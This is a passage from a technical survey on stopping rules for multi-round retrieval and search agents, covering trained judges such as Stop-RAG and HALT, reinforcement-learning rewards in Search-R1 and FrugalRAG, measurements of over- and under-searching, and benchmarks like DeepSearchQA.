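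$$G_1^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda) \times 0.55 + \lambda \times 0.75,$$

which is 0.65 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.57 when $\lambda = 0.1$. In every case, continuing looks much better than stopping. A rule that compared only the scores after rounds one and two would have found no reason to continue.

The recorded maximum is somewhat too optimistic because it picks the best later round with hindsight, which a running system doesn't have. The judge's own estimates reduce this bias, which may be one reason the combined target worked better in tests.

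In use, the loop stops when the estimate for stopping exceeds the estimate for continuing by more than a margin, which Park and colleagues tuned on separate questions. The judge takes only the question and the retrieved documents as input, because adding the queries and intermediate answers proved unnecessary.

These targets don't include the cost of searching, so the judge learns to stop when more text would harm the answer, but not when the gain would be too small to justify the money. To include it, a designer could subtract $c$ for each further search before taking the maximum. In the example, with $c = 0.05$, continuing would be worth the larger of 0.25 − 0.05 and 0.75 − 0.10, which is 0.65.

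#### Results

Park and colleagues first added the judge to their own loop, which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and kept one document per round. They compared the judge with always running ten rounds and with asking the Llama model whether to stop. The table shows exact-match scores on 1,000 questions per set, with the average number of rounds in brackets where they reported it.

| Test set | Always ten rounds | Llama decides | Stop-RAG |
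|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 34.5 | 34.2 (7.6) | 36.8 (8.6) |
| HotpotQA | 51.0 | 51.4 | 52.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 64.9 | 64.9 (5.0) | 68.2 (5.1) |

The 2WikiMultihopQA result is the strongest evidence that the judge chooses good stopping points. The judge used almost the same number of rounds as the Llama model did when deciding for itself when to stop, but scored 3.3 points higher. On MuSiQue, part of the judge's 2.6-point lead over the Llama model may come from running an extra round on average.

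On MuSiQue, ten rounds retrieved slightly more of the needed documents than Stop-RAG did (68.2% against 66.5%) but led to fewer correct answers, which fits the idea that the extra documents were a distraction. If so, a fixed limit of five or eight rounds might also have beaten ten. The experiment didn't test either, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required a trained judge.

The judge helped less when Park and colleagues added it to CoRAG. Exact match rose from 30.9 to 31.5 on MuSiQue and from 65.3 to 65.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but fell from 55.0 to 54.7 on HotpotQA, a difference of only three questions. Park and colleagues suggest that training on chains of a set length made CoRAG better at ignoring distractors, so early stopping had less harm to prevent. They also point out that HotpotQA's collection is larger, so later searches may still find something useful.

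They also tested a simpler judge trained only on yes-or-no labels for whether stopping scored higher than continuing. On MuSiQue it reached 33.3, lower than always running ten rounds. Using only recorded scores gave 36.0, as did looking only one round ahead. A likely reason for the yes-or-no judge's low score is that its labels treat a difference of 0.01 the same as one of 0.50. Training then gives close calls, where a mistake barely changes the score, as much weight as states where the choice matters a great deal.

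### Choosing what to train

The four judges need different data and add different amounts of work to the loop.

| Judge | Training data | Extra work in use | Evidence on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-RAG | Questions with answers, and the system's own attempts at them | A draft answer and one critic call per round | May need retraining when the answering model or retriever changes |
| S2G-RAG | 2,804 states labelled by GPT-4o-mini | One judge call per round, plus sentence selection | Worked with a stronger answering model without retraining |
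| HALT | 9,626 claim and sentence pairs from annotated questions | One call to write claims, then a check of each claim against each new sentence | Worked on other test sets and a larger agent, but seldom stopped on all of Wikipedia |
| Stop-RAG | Questions with answers, full trajectories, and eight answers per state | One pass through a small text encoder per round | Smaller gains when added to CoRAG |

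Stop-RAG takes little compute to run but a lot to prepare. With ten rounds, each training question requires about 80 sampled answers in addition to the searches. The scores computed from these answers are specific to the model that generated them. A model that handles distractors better would gain more from further searching, so changing the answering model requires new scores.

SIM-RAG's critic also depends on the system that produced its labels. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* applied the published critic to Search-R1 without retraining it. Across 200 questions, the critic's decisions changed eight right answers to wrong ones and corrected none. A judge in the style of S2G-RAG, trained on Search-R1's states, did better.

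There is little direct evidence about which judge stops best. Roh and Han trained their own versions of the SIM-RAG and Stop-RAG judges and ran them on the same Self-Ask trajectories as HALT. At the standard threshold, each stopped the loop on fewer than 2% of questions. Lower thresholds saved more loops, but none of them preserved accuracy on all three test sets. This isn't a fair test of the original Stop-RAG, because Roh and Han trained their version to predict a yes-or-no label, much like the variant that did badly in Park and colleagues' own experiment.

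The untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompted to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, cut the number of loops on HotpotQA by 28%, more than HALT did with generated claims. But it often stopped too early, and its F1 was 1.9 points lower than HALT's. A prompted judge is worth trying before training one, since it takes an afternoon to set up and provides a baseline for the trained judge.

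S2G-RAG is the most attractive design when the loop also writes poor queries, because one judge call both decides whether to stop and helps improve the next query. Its gap items also show why a search continued. HALT makes sense when the needed facts are predictable. For example, a system that checks insurance claims may need the same four documents every time, and an expert can write the list once. Using that list would avoid the weak generated claims that limited HALT on open questions. Stop-RAG fits a stable system with many logged questions, especially if extra documents often make good answers worse.

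None of these judges works well when the collection doesn't contain a needed fact. S2G-RAG and HALT will keep searching for it until the search budget runs out. Stop-RAG could in principle learn that further searching is hopeless, but Park and colleagues removed training states in which neither stopping nor continuing earned any score. This made training more stable, but the judge wasn't trained on the hopeless cases, so its estimates for them may be far too high. With S2G-RAG and HALT, exhausting the budget without the judge's approval is at least a usable sign that the system should decline to answer.

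S2G-RAG, HALT and Stop-RAG judge all the evidence collected so far, but Iter-RetGen discards the old passages in every round. If HALT were added to Iter-RetGen, it could match one claim in round one and another in round two, then stop when the prompt contains only the evidence for the second. The simplest fix is to save the matching sentences and include them in the final prompt.

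## Leaving the decision to the searching model

A search agent doesn't need a separate judge, because the language model that writes the queries also chooses when to answer. Reinforcement learning can train it to do both. But the usual reward depends only on the final answer, which gives the model little guidance on when to stop. Models also often keep searching after correctly judging several results in a row to be useless, so a model that judges its evidence well may still stop at the wrong time.

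### How Search-R1 learns to search

Search-R1, a search agent from 2025, writes its reasoning, queries and answers between markers that the surrounding software recognises. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the software runs a search whenever the model finishes a query, then inserts the retrieved documents into the text. The model reasons about them and writes another query or an answer.

During training, the model attempts questions with known answers and receives a reward after each attempt:

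$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The training algorithm then makes the text of successful attempts more likely. One such algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt each question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

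A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the model attempts the Lost Gravity question eight times. In three attempts it correctly answers "Germany" after two searches, in another three it gives the same answer after five searches, and in the other two it answers incorrectly. The average reward is 0.75, so all six correct attempts have an advantage of about 0.58. Training reinforces the three needless searches as strongly as the two useful ones. A lucky guess with no search would receive the same reward. If all eight attempts were correct, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

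This reward can still teach a model something about stopping, but only through accuracy. If long searches end in wrong answers more often than short ones, the model will gradually search less. The reward does not discourage extra searches that leave accuracy unchanged.

Search-R1 seems to have learned a habit of searching once or twice. *FrugalRAG* (Java, Koundinyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it averaged 1.28 searches on HotpotQA, 1.89 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.36 on MuSiQue. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of much harder research questions, a larger version of Search-R1 averaged only 1.69 searches and answered 11.1% of the questions correctly.

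### Rewarding confident searches

Wu and colleagues changed the reward to take account of how sure the model is when it searches. For each attempt, they take the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in its search queries, including the markers around them. Call it $p_{\min}$. The new reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and } p_{\min} > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

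An attempt with no searches only had to be correct to earn a reward. When the model searched, a correct answer earned no reward if the model's confidence in a query was below the threshold $\beta$, which was 0.4.

The idea came from an experiment in which four small versions of Search-R1 answered each question five times. Attempts with higher query confidence usually matched or beat the others in accuracy, with leads of up to 3.8 points on HotpotQA and about 6 on Bamboogle, though several comparisons were tied. The researchers took low confidence as a sign that the model was unsure what it knew and what it needed to look up.

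Training with this reward from the start prevented the model from learning to search effectively, so the experiment applied it to an already trained 3-billion-parameter Search-R1. The table compares the result with continued training under the ordinary reward. Exact match is averaged over seven test sets.

| Measure | Ordinary reward | Confidence-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.9 | 34.4 |
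| Over-search rate | 21.1% | 19.9% |
| Under-search rate | 42.0% | 34.7% |

The new reward raised accuracy and reduced under-search but hardly changed over-search. That makes sense, because the formula doesn't penalize searches, and a model can be very confident when it looks up something it already knows. The threshold mattered little, with average scores of 34.1 at $\beta = 0.2$ and 33.6 at 0.6.

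### Rewarding the right stopping point

FrugalRAG rewards the model for stopping at a particular search. Its training needs a list of the documents that support each answer, but not the answers themselves. Java and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages on 1,000 questions, about a hundredth as many as Search-R1 needed.

The first stage teaches the model to search widely. At each step, the system tries several queries and keeps the one that gives the highest recall of the needed documents. The model learns to imitate the resulting trajectories, 90% of which have no option to finish early. The other 10% keep that option so that the model retains the ability to stop.

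The second stage uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to stop. Let $h^*$ be the first search at which recall reaches a target $\tau$, which the researchers set from the performance of the first-stage model. If the model stops after $h$ searches and the budget is $B$, its normalised error is

$$\Delta_h = \frac{|h - h^*|}{B}.$$

The reward depends on whether it stopped on time, late or early:

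$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\max} + \alpha\, h^*/B & \text{on time} \\ \text{clip}\big(\log\frac{1-\Delta_h}{\Delta_h},\, -R_{\max},\, R_{\max}\big) & \text{late} \\ \text{clip}\big(\log\frac{1-\Delta_h}{\Delta_h},\, -R_{\max},\, 0\big) & \text{early.} \end{cases}$$

Here "clip" keeps a value between the two limits that follow it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of a bonus for stopping on time on questions that need more searches. If the model stops early, the formula sets $h = B$, as if the model had used its whole budget.

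With $B = 6$ and $R_{\max} = 2$, as in the experiments, a question that needs two searches gives these rewards.

| Searches before stopping | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.69 | $2 + \alpha/3$ | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

This reward distinguishes a model that stops after two searches from one that stops after five, which Search-R1's reward does not. But it measures retrieved documents, so a model that could answer from memory loses reward if it doesn't search.

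The next table compares FrugalRAG with the first-stage model and with a model that only imitated trajectories in which the agent had chosen to finish. Scores are the percentage of answers a language model judged correct, with the average number of searches in brackets.

| Test set | First stage only | Imitating finished trajectories | FrugalRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.6 (10.9) | 57.8 (2.8) | 58.5 (2.9) |
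| 2WikiMultihopQA | 46.8 (10.8) | 43.8 (3.5) | 50.4 (3.0) |
| MuSiQue | 35.3 (10.9) | 31.8 (3.4) | 36.4 (3.3) |

Reinforcement learning cut the number of searches by about 70% compared with the first stage, and accuracy rose on two of the three datasets. On HotpotQA, simple imitation did nearly as well.

The model also searched more when questions required more hops, averaging 3.1 searches on two-hop MuSiQue questions, 3.9 on three-hop ones and 4.2 on four-hop ones. After training on HotpotQA with a budget of six, it averaged about eight searches on BrowseComp-Plus and answered 20.5% correctly, nearly twice as many as the larger Search-R1.

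Java and colleagues write that fixed budgets consistently did worse than FrugalRAG's learned rule, but their recall figures are mixed. On HotpotQA, the first-stage model reached 70.9% recall with a fixed limit of three searches, while FrugalRAG reached 70.4% with an average of 2.89. On MuSiQue, the fixed limit was five searches and recall was 54.5%, against 53.3% for FrugalRAG with an average of 3.3. FrugalRAG had higher recall on 2WikiMultihopQA (58.8% against 55.4%), but it averaged three searches there against a fixed limit of two. Removing the penalty for stopping late also changed little on HotpotQA, raising the average from 2.89 searches to 3.14 with almost the same recall.

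### How often agents stop at the wrong time

Three studies have measured how often search agents search too much or too little. Their figures look contradictory until one compares what they count.

Wu and colleagues measured over-search and under-search at individual steps on four multi-hop test sets. They counted a search as over-search if the model, when asked, could answer the same sub-question from memory and the text already in its prompt. This applied to 27.7% of Search-R1's searches and 20.2% of those by R1-Searcher, a similar agent. They counted a step without a search as under-search if it contained wrong information, which applied to 34% of such steps for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher. Some of those mistakes may have been bad reasoning that no search would have fixed.

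*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as over-searching when its costs keep rising but the share of questions it handles correctly doesn't. The paper's benchmark, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions. Half are unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", and declining to answer those counts as correct.

To measure over-search, they took the questions that each model answered correctly and cut its searches back to the smallest number that still gave a correct answer. Six models averaged 0.620 searches per question where 0.364 would have been enough. That is an excess of about 70%, but only about one extra search for every four questions. The minimum also includes cases where the model guessed right with fewer searches.

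The benchmark's main cost measure, tokens per correctness (TPC), covers every question, including those the model got wrong:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,n_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}.$$

For question $q$, the model wrote $g_q$ tokens, read $x_q$ tokens and ran $n_q$ searches. The weights come from typical prices, at which one search costs as much as 500 written tokens. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 3 to 19, the TPC roughly doubled, from 4,661 to 9,120, while overall accuracy fell from 60.9% to 60.1%.

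Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. One reason may be that few documents state that something is unknown. When all the relevant evidence indicated that a question had no answer, models declined at least 89% of the time, but documents indicating this made up only 13% to 22% of what they retrieved. In six of the models, telling them that they could decline raised the average rate at which they did so from 50.2% to 60.2%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

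SeekBench tests whether an agent had good evidence when it answered. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025; not the Iter-RetGen team) describes the benchmark, for which experts labeled more than 1,800 steps from 190 trajectories. Each retrieved result gets one point if it is clear and another if it is sufficient to answer the question. An ideal agent answers if and only if the evidence scores two.

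Later work cites SeekBench as finding early answers in 76.5% of trajectories. That figure is hard to interpret on its own because "early" could mean answering when the evidence scores zero or when it scores anything below two.

| Study | What it counts | Measured over | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Searches for what the model could already answer | Search steps | 20.2% and 27.7% |
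| Wu and colleagues | Wrong information given without a search | Steps without a search | 34% and 63% |
| Xie and colleagues | Searches beyond the fewest that give a correct response | Questions handled correctly | About 70% more than needed |
| SeekBench | Answers given before the evidence is good | Trajectories | 76.5%, as later work cites it |

These figures can't be added together or used to decide which error is more common, because they have different denominators and score answers from memory differently. Suppose a model remembers that a German company built Lost Gravity and correctly answers "Germany" without searching. The first two studies would count this as ideal behaviour, but SeekBench would count it as an early answer. If the model searched first, SeekBench would count no error, but the other two would count an over-search.

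Other studies use different definitions. Roh and Han's measure of early stopping depends on a list of required facts, while *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* checks whether Search-R1 kept searching after reaching a correct answer. To compare two agents, a builder therefore has to run both through the same test.

### Learning the wrong cues

A model can also learn to stop for reasons unrelated to its evidence. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRT* that successful trajectories often share superficial features. If most of them end after several turns, a model trained to imitate them may learn to stop whenever the conversation is long. It may also learn to stop when the last message sounds confident. Either habit could look like good judgement on test questions similar to the training ones but fail on different questions.

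CaRT trains on pairs of trajectories that differ in one important piece of information. In its medical version, a model questions a simulated patient, and a separate model makes the diagnosis.

1. Find a point where one question and its answer raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50%. Label this trajectory "terminate".
2. Replace that last question and answer with a different exchange that leaves the chance of success below 30%. Label this trajectory "continue".
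3. Have GPT-4o write an explanation for each label, and train the model on the explanations and labels together.

The two conversations have the same number of turns, so the model can't tell them apart by length. For a search agent, one trajectory might end with the article on Mack Rides and the other with an article on another roller coaster manufacturer.

Liu, Qu and colleagues report that CaRT made information gathering more efficient and improved success compared with other fine-tuning methods, in both medical diagnosis and mathematics. They didn't test it on document search, where it would need many trajectories with known chances of success at each step.

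### A search tool that stops working

Even without such training, a model may recognise bad evidence when asked. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether that recognition affects when the model stops searching.

The researchers gave ReAct-style agents HotpotQA questions, each with a knowledge base of the ten paragraphs that the dataset supplies for it. The agents could take at most eight actions. To make the search tool fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions.

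The tool behaved in one of six ways: it worked throughout, failed throughout, worked at first and failed from the third result on, or failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered. Success is the average over all six. An agent that gave up at the first bad result would do poorly when the tool later recovered, and one that never gave up would waste its whole budget when the tool stayed broken.

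#### Recording judgements and actions separately

For each result, the researchers copied the conversation up to that point, asked the model in the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't influence the real search. In most conditions they did this after the search had finished, by replaying the recorded trajectory. They could then compare the model's judgement at each step with what the agent did next.

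Where the researchers recorded the models' judgements, the models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most models also recognised useful results, calling a paragraph that contained a needed fact useful 77% to 98% of the time when it first appeared. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

The models' actions hardly reflected these judgements. The next table covers questions on which the tool failed every time and the model judged five results in a row useless.

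| Model | Questions with five useless judgements in a row | Questions it then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |

Otherwise, the agents searched until their budget ran out. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant and recalled a relevant fact at the sixth step, but never gave an answer. When the software forced it to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions.

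A one-word reply on a copy of the conversation may not reflect how the model judged the results during the search, but the open models' written reasoning usually contained the same judgements. When only these written judgements are counted, Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 287 questions after calling five results useless.

#### Comparing agents at the same step

An agent that answers more often after five bad results than after two might be responding to the results, or it might just be responding to the time. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues compared histories of equal length. After $t$ results,

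$$\begin{aligned}\Delta ={}& P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all } t \text{ results judged useless}) \\ &- P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest judged useless, an earlier one useful}),\end{aligned}$$

which they averaged over $t = 3$ to 6. For example, they compared five useless results in a row with a sequence in which only the second result was useful. Both histories have five results and end with a useless one, but the current run of useless results is five in the first and three in the second.

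$\Delta$ is zero if an agent stops after a set number of steps or at a deadline, and positive if it becomes more likely to stop as useless results pile up. It is negative if the agent answers more readily when it has found something useful earlier, which can be sensible.

All four open models had a negative $\Delta$ without help, from −0.02 to −0.11. This could be because they answered using earlier useful evidence, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of useless judgements. In the three smallest models, each additional useless judgement lowered the chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

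#### What changing the prompt did

The original prompt left out the eight-action budget and the fact that an unanswered question would count as wrong, so continuing to search could have been a reasonable choice. Zhang and colleagues tested several prompts that gave the agents more information, and a rule that the surrounding software enforced. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with $\Delta$ in brackets.

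| Model | Unaided | Permission | Stated budget | Stated rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 (−0.11) | 21.3 (−0.16) | 32.8 (−0.18) | 20.6 (−0.31) | 23.7 (+0.33) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 (−0.02) | 26.9 (−0.19) | 31.2 (−0.10) | 26.7 (+0.09) | 32.8 (+0.37) |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 (−0.06) | 42.3 (−0.32) | 46.4 (−0.20) | 43.9 (−0.18) | 47.4 (+0.33) |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 (−0.07) | 51.7 (+0.01) | 58.1 (0.00) | 52.6 (+0.08) | 57.2 (+0.33) |

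The **Permission** instruction allowed the agents to answer from their own knowledge. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but without regard to the evidence. When the tool was set to fail three times and then recover, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

With **a stated budget**, the models were given the number of actions allowed, a countdown and a warning that an unanswered question would count as wrong. This raised success in all four models, mainly by getting them to answer before their actions ran out. When a tool failed permanently, the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers at the last action. With the budget doubled to 16 actions, these models typically answered at the sixteenth and made about twice as many tool calls, but succeeded no more often.

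Under a stated rule, the agents had to stop and answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, while the other two often answered early regardless of what they had found. Adding a running total of useless results to the prompt didn't help either, and $\Delta$ in the three smaller models was still between −0.14 and −0.24.

The enforced rule removed every action except "finish" after the model judged five results in a row useless. Its positive $\Delta$ follows from how it works, so the evidence in its favour is that success rose in all four models and that doubling the budget didn't delay the answers. But a stated budget did at least as well in two of the models, and combining it with the rule gave the best result for the three smaller ones.

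Part of the gain came from stopping at all, regardless of timing. When the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-7B's judgements with random ones that had the same share of "useless" verdicts, the model scored 22.6, close to the 23.7 it scored with its own judgements. Qwen3-8B scored 45.3 with random judgements, little better than its unaided score of 44.8, so timing mattered more for that model.

Asking for judgements adds three to five short model calls per question. The software can avoid most of these calls by looking for phrases in the model's reasoning that dismiss a result. That kept success within one point of the enforced rule for three models, but didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote down a judgement. Counting how many of the question's words appeared in the result did about as well as asking the model, but unrelated paragraphs are unusually easy to catch that way.

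#### Larger and specially trained models

Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. With a tool that failed throughout, it answered 69 of 100 questions without the enforced rule. At the same step, it was also more likely to stop if the tool had been failing for longer (a difference of 0.12). But on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule was triggered, the model without the rule had used its whole budget. The rule raised its success with the failing tool from 40% to 51%, but the gain over all six conditions was 2.2 points and not statistically significant.

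Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before each action made it stop much sooner, but again regardless of the evidence. When the tool failed every time, the model answered 97% of questions, up from 11% without the long reasoning. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before getting any real result.

Search-R1's training didn't solve the problem either. When its search tool failed permanently, the model answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. At a given step, it was no more likely to stop if the tool had been failing for longer. It also called 89% of genuine results useless, so its judgements are of little help in explaining why it stopped. One would expect this behaviour from a reward that never distinguished a timely stop from a late one.

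Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with a different prompt, which stated that it would lose 0.05 points for each call and earn one point for a correct answer. With this prompt it scored 66.3% on 200 questions, compared with 61.1% under the enforced rule and 51.8% unaided. It still didn't base its stopping on the evidence, since it answered almost every question, typically at the seventh action. This prompt may be enough for a builder who cares only about accuracy under a known budget.

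#### How far the results carry

The main pattern held on 300 new HotpotQA questions and on FEVER, a fact-checking test. It was weaker but still held when the failed results were on the right topic. With distractors from the same question, the models labelled 84% to 97% of the results useless, and after five such labels they answered 2% to 23% of questions.

All of these were artificial failures in tiny knowledge bases. A real search engine might return an outdated page or half of the needed fact, and a new query could reach millions of other documents. Most of the tests used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The stronger models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol, labelled judgements for the study but did not act as search agents.

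The threshold of five also suited these failures, because a tool that recovered did so after at most three bad results. When the researchers delayed recovery until after five bad results, the enforced rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. Forced answers also rely on the model remembering something relevant. With private documents it usually won't, so the software should allow "I don't know" as an answer.

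### Whether the model "knows" that searching is useless

The judgements in this experiment concern results the agent has already seen. A model can correctly call five results useless and still have good reason to expect the sixth to help, for example if a failing tool is about to recover. Its replies therefore show that it can recognise bad evidence, but not that it can tell when another search is pointless.

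Zhang and colleagues also prompted three of the models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, which may partly explain its persistence. That explanation doesn't fit the other two models, which usually continued even when their own estimates favoured answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 such points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. These estimates are self-reports, and a model may produce them by a different process from the one that selects its next action.

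The gap was also smaller when the agent had a working backup search tool. Qwen3-32B switched to it by the fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, compared with 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two Qwen3 models could evidently act on a bad result by searching again, but they had much more trouble stopping the search to answer.

It is therefore safer to claim that a model can report that its results are useless than that it can tell when to stop. Developers can still use these reports if the software counts them and ends the search after a set number. They should choose that number from logs of how often the real search tool returns useful results after bad ones, and compare the finished rule with simply telling the model its budget.

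## Stopping when the question has no single answer

A stopping rule has much less evidence to use when the output is a complete list or a research report than when it is a short answer. TASR stops when an answer repeats, but two drafts of a report rarely match word for word, and an unchanged list may only mean that the last query was poor. Token probabilities don't help much either, because the probability of a report's first token doesn't indicate whether a section is missing.

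The bigger problem is that nobody knows how much remains to be found. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for all clinical trials of mRNA vaccines that began in 2024. An agent that has found 40 trials can check that each one fits the request, but it can't tell from those records whether there are 41 trials or 90. HALT stops once the evidence matches every claim on a list, but here the agent has no complete list to check against, because that list is what the user wants. For a report, there may be no fixed total to find, since a longer report could always cover more.

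### DeepSearchQA

Researchers at Google released DeepSearchQA in December 2025 to test whether agents can find complete answers. It has 900 tasks in 17 fields, and agents answer them by searching the open web. Some tasks have a single obscure answer and others have a set of answers. One task is to list every country that had between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

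The tasks differ in how hard it is to know when to stop. An agent answering the question about countries can stop once it has checked every country in the World Bank's data. Another task, shown in Hugging Face's copy of the dataset, asks for "the two songs" by a certain artist that went viral on TikTok, so the agent knows it needs two. The request for clinical trials has no such stopping point, and good scores on DeepSearchQA may not carry over to it.

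#### Scoring missing and surplus items

Let $S$ be the set of items the agent submits and $G$ the correct set. Precision is the share of submitted items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the agent submitted:

$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}.$$

F1 combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) with the same formula as for short answers, but counts items instead of words. If there are ten correct items, an agent that submits eight of them and nothing else has $P = 1$ and $R = 0.8$, for an F1 of 0.89. An agent that submits all ten plus two wrong ones has $P = 0.83$ and $R = 1$, for an F1 of 0.91. The scores are almost equal, though a user may care far more about missing items than wrong ones, or the reverse.

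Gupta and colleagues also put each response into one of four categories. The table gives percentages for four systems from their January 2026 paper. The paper doesn't list the "some items missing" percentages, so that column is 100 minus the other three.

| System | Exactly right | Some items missing | All items, plus wrong ones | Nothing right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
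| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 12.6 | 8.1 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 20.8 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 20.1 | 66.5 |

All four systems produced incomplete lists more often than complete lists with wrong additions. Gupta and colleagues interpret the incomplete lists as stopping too early, and the wrong additions as failing to recognise that the search was complete. That interpretation goes beyond the data, because they scored only the final answers, not the searches. An agent can also miss an item by looking in the wrong place, or include a wrong one by filtering badly.

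In one of the paper's examples, the task was to list the botanists with papers in a certain library collection who had never held a particular professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the right names but didn't remove the botanists who had held the post. The paper classes this as a failure of the stopping criterion, but stopping earlier or later wouldn't have fixed it. A task about airport punctuality is a clearer example of stopping too early. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, couldn't open it, and gave up. The Gemini agent found the same data, went on to other sources, and got part of the answer.

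#### Current scores

Scores have risen a lot since January. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at an F1 of 95.0. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives 94.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 94.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Average F1 can't rise much further, but an average of 95 doesn't mean that 95% of the lists are perfect. The Gemini agent had an F1 of 82, but only 66% of its lists were perfect.

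The search setup matters as well as the model. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, tested four models with several search engines and limits of 1, 5 and 25 searches. Its best result in August 2026 was 77.0% accuracy, from Claude Opus 5 with a limit of 25 searches. OpenRouter may have counted only perfect lists as correct, in which case this result can't be compared with the F1 scores.

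### Search effort in research products

Developers' documents more readily describe how much extra effort helps than how their products decide to stop. Google's DeepSearchQA paper treats the Gemini Deep Research Agent as a black box, but it reports that the share of exactly right responses rose from 67.2% with one attempt per task to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. The discussion of this result doesn't explain how the attempts became one answer. If a task counted as solved whenever any attempt was right, a user would still have to work out which attempt to trust.

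For reports, extra effort can also go into planning and editing. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which several agents explore sources and agree on a plan, others research and draft the sections in parallel, and a final review picks out passages to revise. Combining several planners' views helped, but refining the plan further had mixed effects. An automatic judge rated the reports more readable on average with more editing, though the trend differed between the two benchmarks. A product therefore needs separate limits for planning, searching and editing, since more of one may help when more of another doesn't.

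Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists two tests of agentic search, Humanity's Last Exam and DRACO. DRACO grades research reports against expert checklists that cover completeness as well as accuracy. Such a checklist helps score a finished report, but the agent doesn't have it while searching.

### Watching for stagnation

Although an agent can't measure how much is missing, it can check whether its searches still bring in anything new. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) followed seven research agents step by step and found that they made most of their progress early. After the first few searches, the agents found fewer new relevant documents and increasingly retrieved ones they had already seen. In one run, the agent could have answered at step 8 but continued until step 23.

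The controller they published in August 2026 calculates four signals after each search. The main one is document novelty, the share of the retrieved documents $D_t$ that no earlier search had returned:

$$\text{Nov}_t = \frac{|D_t \setminus D_{1:t-1}|}{|D_t|}.$$

If a search returns five documents and four have appeared before, novelty is 0.2. Query diversity is the distance between consecutive queries, measured the same way semantic early stopping measures the distance between drafts, so it falls towards zero when the agent keeps rewording the same query. A third signal compares the query with the user's question, to catch searches that are new only because they have drifted off topic. The fourth, criteria coverage, scores each of the question's requirements as 1 if the evidence covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all, then averages the scores.

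A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiments, reads the signals and decides whether the agent should continue, stop or change direction. To change direction, a model criticises the search so far and writes a very different query. This option is for cases where novelty is low because of a bad query rather than an exhausted source.

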